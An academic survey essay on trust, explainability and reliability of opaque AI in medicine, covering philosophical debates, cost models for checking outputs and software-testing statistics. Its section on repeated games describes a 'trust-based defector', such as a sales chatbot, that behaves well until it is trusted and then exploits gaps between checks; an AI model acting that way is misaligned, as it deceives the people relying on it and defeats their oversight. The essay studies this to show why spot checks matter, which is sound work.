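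Counting checks would not distinguish the experienced doctor from the enthusiast. Ferrario and Loi separate them by adding two conditions. The belief must be justified, for instance by tests of the program, and the program's trustworthiness must have caused it. Alon Jacovi and colleagues had already proposed the causal condition, which researchers can test by making a program worse and seeing whether its users trust it less. The enthusiast would probably trust the worse program just as much, because its interface would be as pleasant as before. A doctor who has read good test results but isn't free to check the program doesn't count as trusting it either, since her belief isn't why she doesn't check. The radiologist with a hundred images waiting may be in that position.

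On this account, explaining a program's outputs to a doctor does not justify her trust in it. Suppose the program displays a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to its score. If the doctor studies the map to decide whether to accept the score, she is monitoring the program, so by definition she is trusting it less. If she stops checking because the program supplies heat maps, her trust is unjustified, since the maps do not show how often the program is right. Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations can help developers find faults. But the reason to trust the corrected program is that it does well in tests, and a doctor need not know how the developers improved it.

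The patient, by contrast, is asked to trust the doctor and the program together, which Ferrario and Loi call the "AI-user dyad". An explanation may make the pair more reliable even if it cannot improve the program. In their example, a dermatologist and a program disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the program because it is more accurate, on average, than doctors with his level of experience. Then a heat map shows that the pixels that most influenced the program's answer lie far from the lesion, and he follows his own judgement. His patient has less reason to worry about the program's mistakes because he is watching for them. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust AI fully.

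The conclusion depends on doctors' checks correcting more errors than they introduce. A dermatologist who overrules a more accurate program will often be wrong, unless something helps him recognize the program's errors. The misplaced heat map helped him do so, but a program can also give a wrong answer based on the right spot, and the map would then reassure him. If checking made the pair less accurate than the program alone, the patient should want her doctor to stop checking. Ferrario and Loi say only that explanations *may* help, and call for studies that measure the accuracy of doctor and program together. Patients are unlikely to see such figures for their own doctor, so Ferrario and Loi suggest explainability as a stand-in, which works only if explanations help doctors catch errors.

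### Whether trust needs an explanation

Governments have assumed a closer connection between trust and explainability. An Australian policy of September 2024 noted that public trust in AI was low and recommended that agencies make their use of it transparent and explainable. Sam Baron discussed the policy in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the radio programme *Philosopher's Zone*. In *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), he argues that explainability is not necessary for any kind of trust appropriate for AI.

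Baron reaches this view by distinguishing kinds of trust. Some require goodwill or a moral commitment. Someone who trusts a friend in this way to feed her cat needs some understanding of why the friend would do it, so explanation matters. But Baron thinks that today's AI systems lack the mental life that goodwill requires, so trusting them in this way is a mistake even if they can be explained. Other kinds of trust, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude and Nickel's discretionary authority, do suit AI. For these, Baron says, good evidence that the system works is enough, and people can get it by comparing the system's answers with the facts across varied cases. He imagines someone who finds an alien device that suggests recipes. If the suggestions keep turning out well, she can reasonably go on using it, though nobody on Earth could explain how it works.

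The example of the device makes the argument look easier than it is. Its owner finds out the same evening whether she likes the dish, and a bad one spoils only one meal. A radiologist who clears a woman may not learn of a mistake for a year, if ever. A hospital could still collect the outcomes and compare them with the scores, so this does not refute Baron, but one doctor's experience is a poor substitute for that record.

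Ning Fan replied in the same journal, *Philosophy and Technology*, with *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Fan holds that opacity makes these systems inappropriate objects of trust. Fan is therefore disputing Baron's claim that a sound record is enough for the kinds of trust that suit AI. Robertson sides with Baron and argues that his case is stronger than Fan allows. Mitchell, also in *Philosophy and Technology*, defends the more modest claim that opacity by itself should not entirely prevent people from trusting AI.

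Baron's disagreement with von Eschenbach is probably shallower. Both think the morally loaded kind of trust requires some insight into how and why a decision was made, and both look to the people around the software for it. They disagree mainly about whether anything less should be called trust.

Explanations may be needed for reasons unrelated to trust. Baron gives the example of a person who receives a notice of a large debt from a welfare agency that used AI to work out the sum. She needs an explanation that would let her challenge the debt, and "the AI worked it out" does not help her do that. He also suggests that a society might be morally better off if it gave up some efficiency and used systems it understood.

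### When distrust is the right attitude

People can have good reason to distrust a system even if it is reliable, certified and explainable. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) imagines a program that estimates a person's future risk of many illnesses. Independent agencies have certified it, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer has good reason to be wary, because the insurer would profit from overestimates, even if there are none. She might also object to a machine making such decisions at all, and improving the program would not answer that objection.

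Some objections to trusting a system are about what people do with it. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were correct, a judge who sentenced people on that basis would violate their right to a fair process. Wood notes that peacekeepers may distrust a drone that an ordinary army unit finds trustworthy, because they have a different mission.

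Paaßen and colleagues also distinguish those who choose to use AI from those who are subject to it. In Luhmann's terms, a doctor who adopts the program takes a risk, while a patient who had no say faces a danger from its errors. If only those who decide can trust, asking such patients to trust the program is pointless, though they can question the institution that chose it.

Healthy distrust can be partial. Paaßen and colleagues recommend trusting a system on the tasks its developers trained it for and distrusting it on others. A radiologist could accept scores for images from the makes of X-ray machine in the training set and be suspicious of the rest. An accurate explanation might rightly increase her distrust. In the psychological research that Paaßen and colleagues review, distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies failed, but distrust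 also led people to reject correct information. A radiologist who doubted every low score would recall many healthy women for more tests.

The insurer's customer may distrust the insurer rather than the program, as Sutrop's view would imply. Most of her suspicion would disappear if her own doctor used the same scores to decide whom to screen. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, sees a drawback in restricting trust to agents, because it also restricts our ability to distrust anything else. The restriction does little harm in the insurer's case, since there is a company to distrust. It is more awkward for the radiologist, who may suspect the program on unfamiliar images while thinking well of everyone who made it. She could call it unreliable on those images, but she doesn't yet know that it is.

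### What a hospital would do differently

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Apart from Starke and colleagues, nearly everyone could agree that a screening program has no goodwill toward anyone and that the people behind it are accountable for it. If Nguyen wrote "rely on without questioning" wherever he writes "trust", Ryan could accept most of what he says about ropes. A hospital that replaced "trust" with "rely on" in its guidelines would still have to decide who looks at an image with a low score.

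Ferrario and Loi's question about monitoring does bear on that decision. If the hospital tells patients that a doctor checks the program, it has to give her time to do so, or she will act much like the enthusiast, whatever she believes. Nickel's point about commitments matters when the hospital buys the program. The hospital could ask the company to state in writing which patients and machines the program suits and to report any failures it discovers, so that the radiologist knows what to expect and who must answer if she doesn't get it. Ryan's and Hatherley's worry about responsibility would be a reason to name a person who answers for a missed tumour, which the hospital could do without settling whether anyone had trusted the software.

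The disagreement between Baron and Fan could affect what the program is allowed to do. If a sound record is enough, the hospital might let the program clear some images without a doctor reading them. If opacity rules out that kind of trust, no record would justify doing so, and a doctor would have to keep reading every image, even if the program missed fewer tumours than she did.

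## Arguments over whether a good record can replace insight

A hospital that let a program clear mammograms by itself would be relying on the program's record, because nobody could say why a particular woman received a low score. Whether this would be reasonable depends on whether a person may believe an output because the process behind it is reliable, without knowing how the process works.

A child who sees rain through the window has good reason to believe it is raining, though she knows nothing about light or the retina. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, a general theory on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek extended this theory to computer simulations in 2018 as computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma then applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*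 (2021), using the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff can be justified in believing a dose is right if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if none of them could follow the calculation.

### Reliability and luck

Durán and Formanek state the advantage of a reliable process as a comparison of two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given that an unreliable process got the earlier ones right by luck)

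Suppose two mammogram programs have each scored the same 500 images correctly. One responds to signs of tumours, and the other responds to a mark left by one X-ray machine, which the test hospital happened to use for its most worrying cases. Only the first is likely to do well at another hospital. A good record is therefore only evidence of reliability. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) treats reliability as a propensity, meaning a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases.

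The rival approach is to look inside the algorithm for justification, by finding out which features produced the output. Durán and Jongsma object that the usual tools for this are themselves algorithms. If a second program draws a heat map of what influenced the score, the radiologist needs a reason to trust that program too. They still accept transparency as a further sign of reliability. In one passage they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that reliability can be established without it.

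Screening also shows that we have to be careful about which belief a reliable program justifies. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. A program that cleared every woman would meet that standard, since it would be right more than 99 times in 100, but it would never find a cancer. Most flags in screening are false alarms, so a radiologist who concluded from a flag that a woman had cancer would nearly always be wrong. The radiologist could reasonably believe, though, that the woman's risk was well above average, which is a good reason to look again.

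### Three families of indicators

Durán and Formanek listed four reliability indicators: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán later sorted these and other indicators into three groups.

One group of reasons for trusting a program concerns its technical performance. Verification compares the program's calculations with known solutions, and validation compares its outputs with the facts. To validate the mammogram program, testers would compare its scores with biopsy results and later diagnoses for women whose images were not used in training. They could test its robustness by changing details that shouldn't affect the score, such as the brightness of the image. Past failures are also relevant to whether a program should be trusted. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave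 patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent a software fault from harming patients.

Another family, which Durán calls "computer-based scientific practice", concerns whether the concepts built into a program fit what scientists know. His main example is the network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces. When its developers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell from about 95% to 48%. This suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs, but nothing connected the pattern to any theory of crime. The mammogram program has a better basis, because a pathologist can look for cancer cells under a microscope. Its developers still need experts on breast disease to help them decide whether "cancer" includes slow-growing tumours that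 would never cause harm, and how long a woman must remain free of cancer to count as healthy.

The remaining family, "social construction of reliability", covers the debates, repeated tests and clinical trials through which communities accept or reject a program. The name is slightly misleading, because Durán doesn't mean that people can make a program reliable by agreeing that it is. For the mammogram program, this would include tests by hospitals with no stake in the company and a way for radiologists to report failures. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses the case of NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, to show why such scrutiny matters. NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn as someone who shops around for drugs, because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Testers would probably not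 have looked for this error unless someone had mentioned pets' prescriptions.

Durán does not settle how much weight each indicator should have, or what to do when they conflict. He also thinks that a program may be reliable only locally. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. The mismatch shows that a Danish hospital could not simply rely on the program's record in America, though it does not prove that the program was wrong.

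### Aspirin and lithium

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long put results before explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Because knowledge of causes in medicine is so often incomplete, London thinks it matters more to test whether something works than to explain why.

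A convincing explanation can even do harm. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors certain drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. The reasoning was sensible, but a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

However, the analogy with medicines supports a demanding standard. Trials of lithium measured what happened to patients, while many studies of mammogram programs measure only how well the programs' scores match later diagnoses. A program could find more cancers without helping anyone live longer, so a hospital that took London's argument seriously would want trials in patients as well as accuracy figures.

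### Who judges the indicators

Computational reliabilism is an "externalist" theory, meaning that a belief may be justified by something the believer isn't aware of. Suppose two radiologists use programs from different companies. Both companies advertise the same accuracy, but one invented its figures and its program is unreliable. According to the theory, only the radiologist with the reliable program has justified beliefs about her patients, although neither radiologist can tell whether her own program is the reliable one. The theory may be right about justification, but it doesn't help either of them decide what to do with the next image.

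Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that if the theory is to guide action, the person acting needs a justification available to her. They add that this typically requires institutions to divide the work of assessment. The work takes skill because, as Durán points out, developers can produce a good accuracy figure by choosing convenient data and settings.

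A critic could object that, by Durán and Jongsma's own argument, a validation study needs someone to vouch for it just as a heat map does. But other people can check a validation study by counting the biopsies again or repeating the test on new images, whereas they have no list of the network's true reasons to check a heat map against. The radiologist still has to trust the people who did the counting, but those people could know whether their count was right.

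### One woman and the average

Even an honest and thorough test gives only an average, but a woman with a score of 0.03 wants to know whether *she* has cancer. In a related objection, Humphreys argued that a single error can be serious enough to destroy a program's claim to provide knowledge, even if it hardly changes the error rate.

Durán replies that we should first find out whether the error was random. If the program repeats the error under the same conditions, the fault is probably systematic. This test doesn't suit a mammogram program, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same score. Every missed tumour would count as a systematic error, including one that nobody could have seen.

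His idea of conditional reliability is more useful. If a face-recognition program has proved reliable on uncovered faces and people start wearing surgical masks, its users should suspend judgement about masked faces but may keep relying on it for uncovered ones. A hospital could do the same for women with breast implants if it found that its tumour-detection program often missed their tumours.

Checking a program's record separately for different groups of patients helps only with groups that somebody has thought to examine. The accuracy of a program that reads mammograms may vary with a woman's age, the density of her breasts and the make of the X-ray machine, and few of the women it was tested on may have shared her combination of these. Duede (2022) argues that scientists cannot justify relying on deep learning by its past reliability alone, whether they appeal to its general success or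 to a particular model's results on new data.

A defender can answer that every medical test has this problem. The error rate of a potassium test, for example, also comes from other people's blood. But laboratory scientists know that burst cells release potassium, so they can recognise when the usual error rate doesn't apply to a sample. Knowing how a test works can reveal in advance where its record stops applying, whereas testers of an opaque network may have to discover those limits from its mistakes.

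### Disagreement without reasons

A radiologist who disagrees with a colleague can ask him why. He may point to a spiky edge she had overlooked, or she may recognise the edge as a harmless scar. She cannot question an opaque program in this way, so she cannot test the reasoning behind its output against her own knowledge. This is one source of the "justification problem" that Hatherley and colleagues discuss. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) accept that medical AI is often very reliable but argue that its use undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high.

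Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand, and that they should never follow an algorithm blindly. The radiologist can compare the score with other evidence, such as a lump she can feel or an earlier image, but she may not know how to combine the score with that evidence. If she suspects that a fold of skin caused a high score, she cannot tell whether the program has already allowed for it, so she doesn't know how far to discount the score.

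### Human judgement is opaque too

Nobody can fully trace a doctor's reasoning, so it may seem unfair to demand reasons from a program. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to deposits in a particular region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that all her previous classifications were highly accurate. Her account may leave out what led her to the diagnosis, since people cannot observe all their own mental processes. Peters argues that an opaque program can offer similar support if another method highlights the features that influenced it and the developers report its training and accuracy.

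The parallel between doctors and machine learning systems holds for training and accuracy. Patients accept a doctor's judgement without knowing how her brain works, and her past results would be good evidence of her accuracy even if she could not explain them.

The argument is weaker when it comes to reasons. Koskinen points out that in science the justification for a claim need not resemble the thinking that led to it, but it must be public so that others can examine it. The deposits the neuroradiologist points to are useful evidence even if she noticed them only after making up her mind, because another doctor can look at them and knows what they mean. A heat map also marks a place in the image, but if the radiologist sees only ordinary tissue there, she has nothing further to assess.

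People also know more about how other people go wrong than about how programs do. Hospitals can plan for a tired doctor, but a neural network may make mistakes that no person would. Koskinen describes a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. A hundred doctors are less likely to share a weakness than a hundred hospitals that use the same program. These differences do not show that doctors are more accurate, but they do mean that safeguards developed for doctors may not work for programs.

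### The patient's values

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that doctors can decide what to do from a reliable output alone. In their example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Doctors who believe the prediction could still disagree about treatment. For the sake of safety, some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

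One objection to opaque algorithms is that patients cannot choose by their own values if nobody can explain a recommendation. An algorithm might, for example, rank cancer treatments by how long they prolong life when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem is the lack of choice, not the opacity. If the program lists several suitable treatments and the doctor explains their risks and side effects, the patient can decide without knowing how the program produced the list.

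This seems right about most of what a patient needs. A woman deciding whether to have a biopsy needs to know how likely cancer is, what the biopsy involves and what could happen if she waits. She could learn none of that from a list of the network's weights. But she also needs to know what the developers trained the program to predict. If they counted slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed her as cancer, a high score means something different from what she probably assumes. The developers can tell her doctor this even though they cannot explain her score.

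### Who can answer for the result

The same disagreement has arisen over AI in science. Koskinen objects that nobody understands an opaque network well enough to take responsibility for it. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe current scientific practice well, but complains that they leave out responsibility.

Her concern is partly about value judgements. Suppose researchers use a network to sort 100,000 mammograms and estimate how common a type of tumour is. For each borderline image, somebody would ordinarily have to weigh the harm of counting a tumour that isn't there against the harm of missing one. If the network sorts the images, nobody can say how it classified the borderline ones.

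In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that people can take responsibility for a system without understanding everything inside it. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old causes, even if they don't know why he did it. Developers can likewise be responsible if they can design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Peters also warns that Koskinen's stricter condition might let companies use opacity as an excuse.

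In a rejoinder that Peters quotes, Koskinen says that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool without being able to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it, which requires someone who can explain the criteria for individual classifications on request. Peters answers that human classifiers couldn't fully do this either, and that trust can come in degrees. He asks developers to validate their models, work with scientists, monitor performance and provide explanations that are faithful enough for the purpose.

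Koskinen's distinction weakens the example of the parents. Parents may have to pay for a window their child breaks, but that liability doesn't give anyone a reason to believe what the child says. Peters's list of duties is a better answer, because fulfilling those duties would produce evidence about the outputs.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that justified reliance on an opaque system requires reliability rather than trust. In his view, empirical tests must have established that the system is reliable in a given context, and trustworthy researchers must have carried them out properly. His account therefore still involves trust in people, but they are responsible for the tests and need not understand the system. His example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

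### Checking a protein and checking a patient

AlphaFold2 suits Ortmann's argument because researchers can test its predictions without knowing how it makes them. In the CASP competition, organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Entrants predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. AlphaFold2 easily outperformed its rivals in 2020. Researchers who doubt a later prediction can determine the protein's shape themselves, for example by studying how a crystal of it scatters X-rays.

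AlphaFold2 has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, far more than laboratories could check. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova (2024) notes that researchers largely take the predictions at face value in work such as drug discovery, where experiments come much later. She nevertheless argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and concludes that such knowledge can be strongly opaque. Even if she is wrong, a drug company that relies on a wrong structure may discover the problem when the drug fails in the laboratory.

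Koskinen herself sees no problem when an opaque program only suggests hypotheses that scientists then test by other means. A high mammogram score can work this way. It leads to more images and perhaps a biopsy, and a pathologist can tell whether the tissue is cancerous without knowing anything about the program.

A low score usually leads to no further test. Doctors cannot take biopsies from thousands of apparently healthy women, so they learn of many missed tumours only when symptoms appear or at the next screening. Those discoveries make the program's record more complete but come too late for those women to be diagnosed early. A hospital could check sooner by offering MRI scans to a random sample of women the program had cleared.

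Some medical predictions are even harder to check because doctors act on them. If doctors give antibiotics to every premature baby whom an algorithm flags for sepsis and none develops it, the warnings may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Researchers could randomly assign some hospital wards to use the algorithm and compare the babies' health across wards. They would learn whether babies did better with the algorithm, but not which warnings had been correct.

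## Formal models of when to check and how much testing proves

A hospital can accept a program's record as a good reason to believe its outputs and still pay someone to check them. If trust means relying on something with little or no monitoring, the hospital has to decide how much monitoring is worth the money. This is easy to calculate once the hospital knows how often the program is wrong, but measuring that error rate can take a great deal of testing.

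### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an opaque program calculates drug doses, and a pharmacist can check each dose before a nurse gives it. The decision depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a dose is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong dose reaches the patient
- *d*, the chance that a check catches a wrong dose
- *c*, the cost of a check

Without a check, the expected loss on each dose is pL. With a check, the hospital pays c and still suffers the loss whenever the dose is wrong and the pharmacist misses it, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is cheaper if

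c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to c < pdL.

Suppose a check takes £10 of the pharmacist's time and catches half of the wrong doses, and each uncaught error costs £1,000 in extra treatment. Checking then pays if p, the share of doses that are wrong, is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. If 3% of doses are wrong, the errors in 1,000 unchecked doses cost £30,000, while checking them all costs £10,000 and leaves £15,000 of errors, a total of £25,000. If only 1% are wrong, the hospital loses £10,000 without checks and £15,000 with them.

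Unless the pharmacist can tell which doses are riskier, she should therefore check all of them or none. The threshold also depends heavily on how much harm a wrong dose does. If the harm were £100,000, checking would be worth its cost at any error rate above 0.02%, or one dose in 5,000.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) generalise the rule in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker who catches an error must redo the task, which takes effort and may go wrong. If redoing a dose costs £20 and the pharmacist gets it right nine times in ten, catching an error saves £880 instead of £1,000, and the threshold rises to about 2.3%.

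These models also show that a small difference in skill can determine whether a worker should check everything or nothing. Under the simpler rule, if 2.1% of doses are wrong, a pharmacist who catches 50% of errors should check every dose, but a colleague who catches 45% should check none. The worker also bears the effort of checking, while the institution bears most of the loss from uncaught errors. If an uncaught error costs the first pharmacist only the equivalent of £200 in trouble and worry, she has no selfish reason to check until the error rate reaches 10%. Below that rate, she could skip checks that the hospital wants without being biased or mistaken about the program.

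### How opacity changes the sum

Opacity lowers d. A pharmacist who can follow the program's steps may notice that it used last year's body weight. If she sees only the final dose, she can judge whether it looks plausible, but she may catch one error in ten instead of one in two. The threshold then rises from 2% to 10%.

This means that she should check an opaque program less often than a transparent one with the same error rate, because her checks achieve less. The opaque program is still more expensive overall. If both programs get 5% of doses wrong, the transparent one costs the hospital £35 a dose, including checks, and the opaque one costs £50 a dose without checks. Opacity does no such harm when someone can test the answer another way. If the pharmacist can recalculate the dose from a published formula, she doesn't need to know how the program got it.

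Opacity also leaves p uncertain. Suppose the evidence fits error rates of 1% and 5% equally well. For a single dose, the pharmacist can use the average, 3%, and should check. Over many doses, she will also learn from her checks which rate is correct, and if it is 1% she can stop checking.

Someone who never starts checking an AI's answers may never find out whether they are right. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about an answer only by verifying it, and accepting answers unchecked gives them a weaker and over-optimistic impression of the AI. When the simulated users could also see their peers accepting unchecked answers, and this made them more inclined to do the same, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other people's checks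 visible reversed the trend. Biswas presents the simulation as a way to isolate mechanisms, not as a forecast.

Information can also cost more than it is worth. In a scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a team can pay 0.30 to test a source before relying on it, but the result would reduce the team's expected later losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven language models in the study paid for the test anyway.

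### Trust in repeated dealings

Occasional checks are also useful when someone might take advantage of not being watched. A dosing program won't do this, but the company that maintains it might spend less on updates once the hospital stops checking.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this kind of situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players decide whether to cooperate. By default, each gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. Checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 for that round. In one example, a sales chatbot cooperates with a shopper by recommending what suits them and defects by pushing unnecessary extras.

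| Strategy | Conduct | When the player pays to check |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates regardless | Never |
| Always defect | Defects regardless | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until the other player has cooperated three times more than defected, then simply cooperates; returns to tit-for-tat after catching a defection | Every round at first, then one round in four on average |
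| Trust-based defector | Behaves in the same way until trust is established, then always defects | Only until trust is established |

Honest players do better when they trust each other. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each, while two trust-based cooperators earn about 46, because they mostly stop making checks that reduce their payoff.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players to see which strategies would spread. Players tended to copy whoever was doing better and occasionally tried something new. Trust-based cooperators were the most common type when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3, although tit-for-tat did equally well when checks didn't reduce it at all. When the reduction was much larger, players who always defected took over. Trust also did better in longer relationships, since many rounds of cooperation could make up for an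 occasional betrayal. In short relationships with very high stakes, trust-based defectors dominated.

These defectors profit from the gap between checks. If a trust-based cooperator checks one round in four, a defector can cheat undetected for about four rounds. If she checks one round in 20, the cheating lasts for about 18 of the remaining 47 rounds. The best rate of checking was therefore in between, except when checking did not reduce a player's payoff. When checking reduced payoffs only slightly but trusting players rarely checked, adding the trust-based strategies reduced cooperation in the population.

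The hospital is in a similar position with the company, which may take great care during a trial period and less afterwards. A hospital that used only the cost rule would stop checking once the error rate fell below 2%, and the company could exploit this. Spot checks give the company a reason to keep up its standards, even when each check costs more than the errors it catches would have. Han and colleagues add that trusting players should not make it easy for others to learn when they will relax, so the hospital should probably not announce when it will check less.

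The model offers only limited reassurance about opaque systems. Han and colleagues expect people to rely more on trust with intelligent machines because checking them is costly, but in their results, very costly checks lead to defection. They also assume that every check reveals the truth. If a check exposed only one defection in ten, a defector facing a player who checks one round in four could cheat for about 28 of the 47 rounds. Finally, a strategy that spreads because it earns high payoffs may not distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones.

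### What a run of clean cases proves

To use the cost rule, the hospital needs a rough estimate of p. Suppose an expert recalculates *n* doses by a method that catches every error, and finds none. The program's error rate might still be above zero, because even a fairly bad program can get *n* doses right by chance.

If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean run became less than 5% likely:

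(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The hospital therefore needs about 150 test cases with no errors to meet its 2% threshold. If a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.02% and the hospital needs about 15,000. A single error in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need nearly 240 cases to bring it below 2%.

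The 95% means that a program with an error rate of 2% or more would pass the 150-case test less than 5% of the time. The chance that a program that has passed is good enough also depends on how many bad programs companies submit for testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The calculation also requires someone to know the right answer in every case. If the expert's method caught only half of the errors, finding none would be weaker evidence, and the hospital would need about 300 cases instead of 150. If it caught one in ten, the hospital would need about 1,500. Opacity can therefore add work to testing as well as to checking, unless the hospital can find out the right answers another way. For a mammogram program, the usual way is to wait and see which women develop cancer, so testing 15,000 cases means following 15,000 women.

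People who use a program every day gather evidence too, but they may stop worrying long before they have enough. After 150 good doses, the pharmacist has evidence against an error rate of 2% but almost none against a rate of one in 5,000. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They warn that severe failures may be too rare to correct this gap.

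### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems must fail far less often than once in 5,000 uses. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. If the software only just met this standard, testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see a failure among 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, testers would need to run the software for about three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the standard.

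Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that people use slowly but can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. Many medical programs resemble this case, because a hospital can run thousands of stored images through them overnight. But testers must also decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than running the program.

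Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free period should lead us to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours thus has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of working for another 9,000. For even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure, testers must first observe it run that long without failing.

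The only way around this is to start with good reasons for confidence. Bridge builders have them because they understand how loads affect steel and can build for heavier lorries than they expect. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software rarely allows this, because it fails on unusual combinations of events rather than from too great a measurable load. A company's good reputation adds little. If its methods have succeeded on all ten of its previous products and we know nothing else about them, the chance of success on the next is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%, which is too low to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

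Repairs make the difficulty worse. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers fixed each fault as they found it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the faults that were easier to find had already been fixed. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can show that it hasn't. Retraining a neural network may change millions of weights at once, so a hospital has even less reason to rely on the old test results for the new version.

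Understanding how a system works could in principle provide the prior confidence that testing cannot. But these writers were discussing ordinary software, whose code engineers could read, and they still found the available evidence too weak. Making a neural network as readable as an ordinary program would therefore not be enough to show that it fails only once in a billion uses.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. More of the doubt now concerns whether the test equipment and the means of judging the answers are correct. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. An expensive test could show that a dosing program meets a requirement to be right 4,999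 times in 5,000. But if the same program could also, very rarely, kill every patient on a ward, no feasible test could show that this risk was negligible.

### What an average hides

The rule of three applies to a single error rate, but a program may have several. Suppose the dosing program gets 1% of doses wrong at a large site with 90% of the patients and 20% wrong at a small site with the other 10%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, which matches neither site's rate. A hospital that applied the 2% threshold to the overall rate would check every dose.

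| Policy for 1,000 doses | Cost of checks | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | £0 | £29,000 | £29,000 |
| Check everybody | £10,000 | £14,500 | £24,500 |
| Check only the small site | £1,000 | £19,000 | £20,000 |

Here, relying on the average leads to wasted checks, but it can also lead the hospital to skip worthwhile ones. If the error rate at the small site were 5%, the overall rate would be 1.4%, and the hospital would check nobody, even though checks at the small site would be worthwhile.

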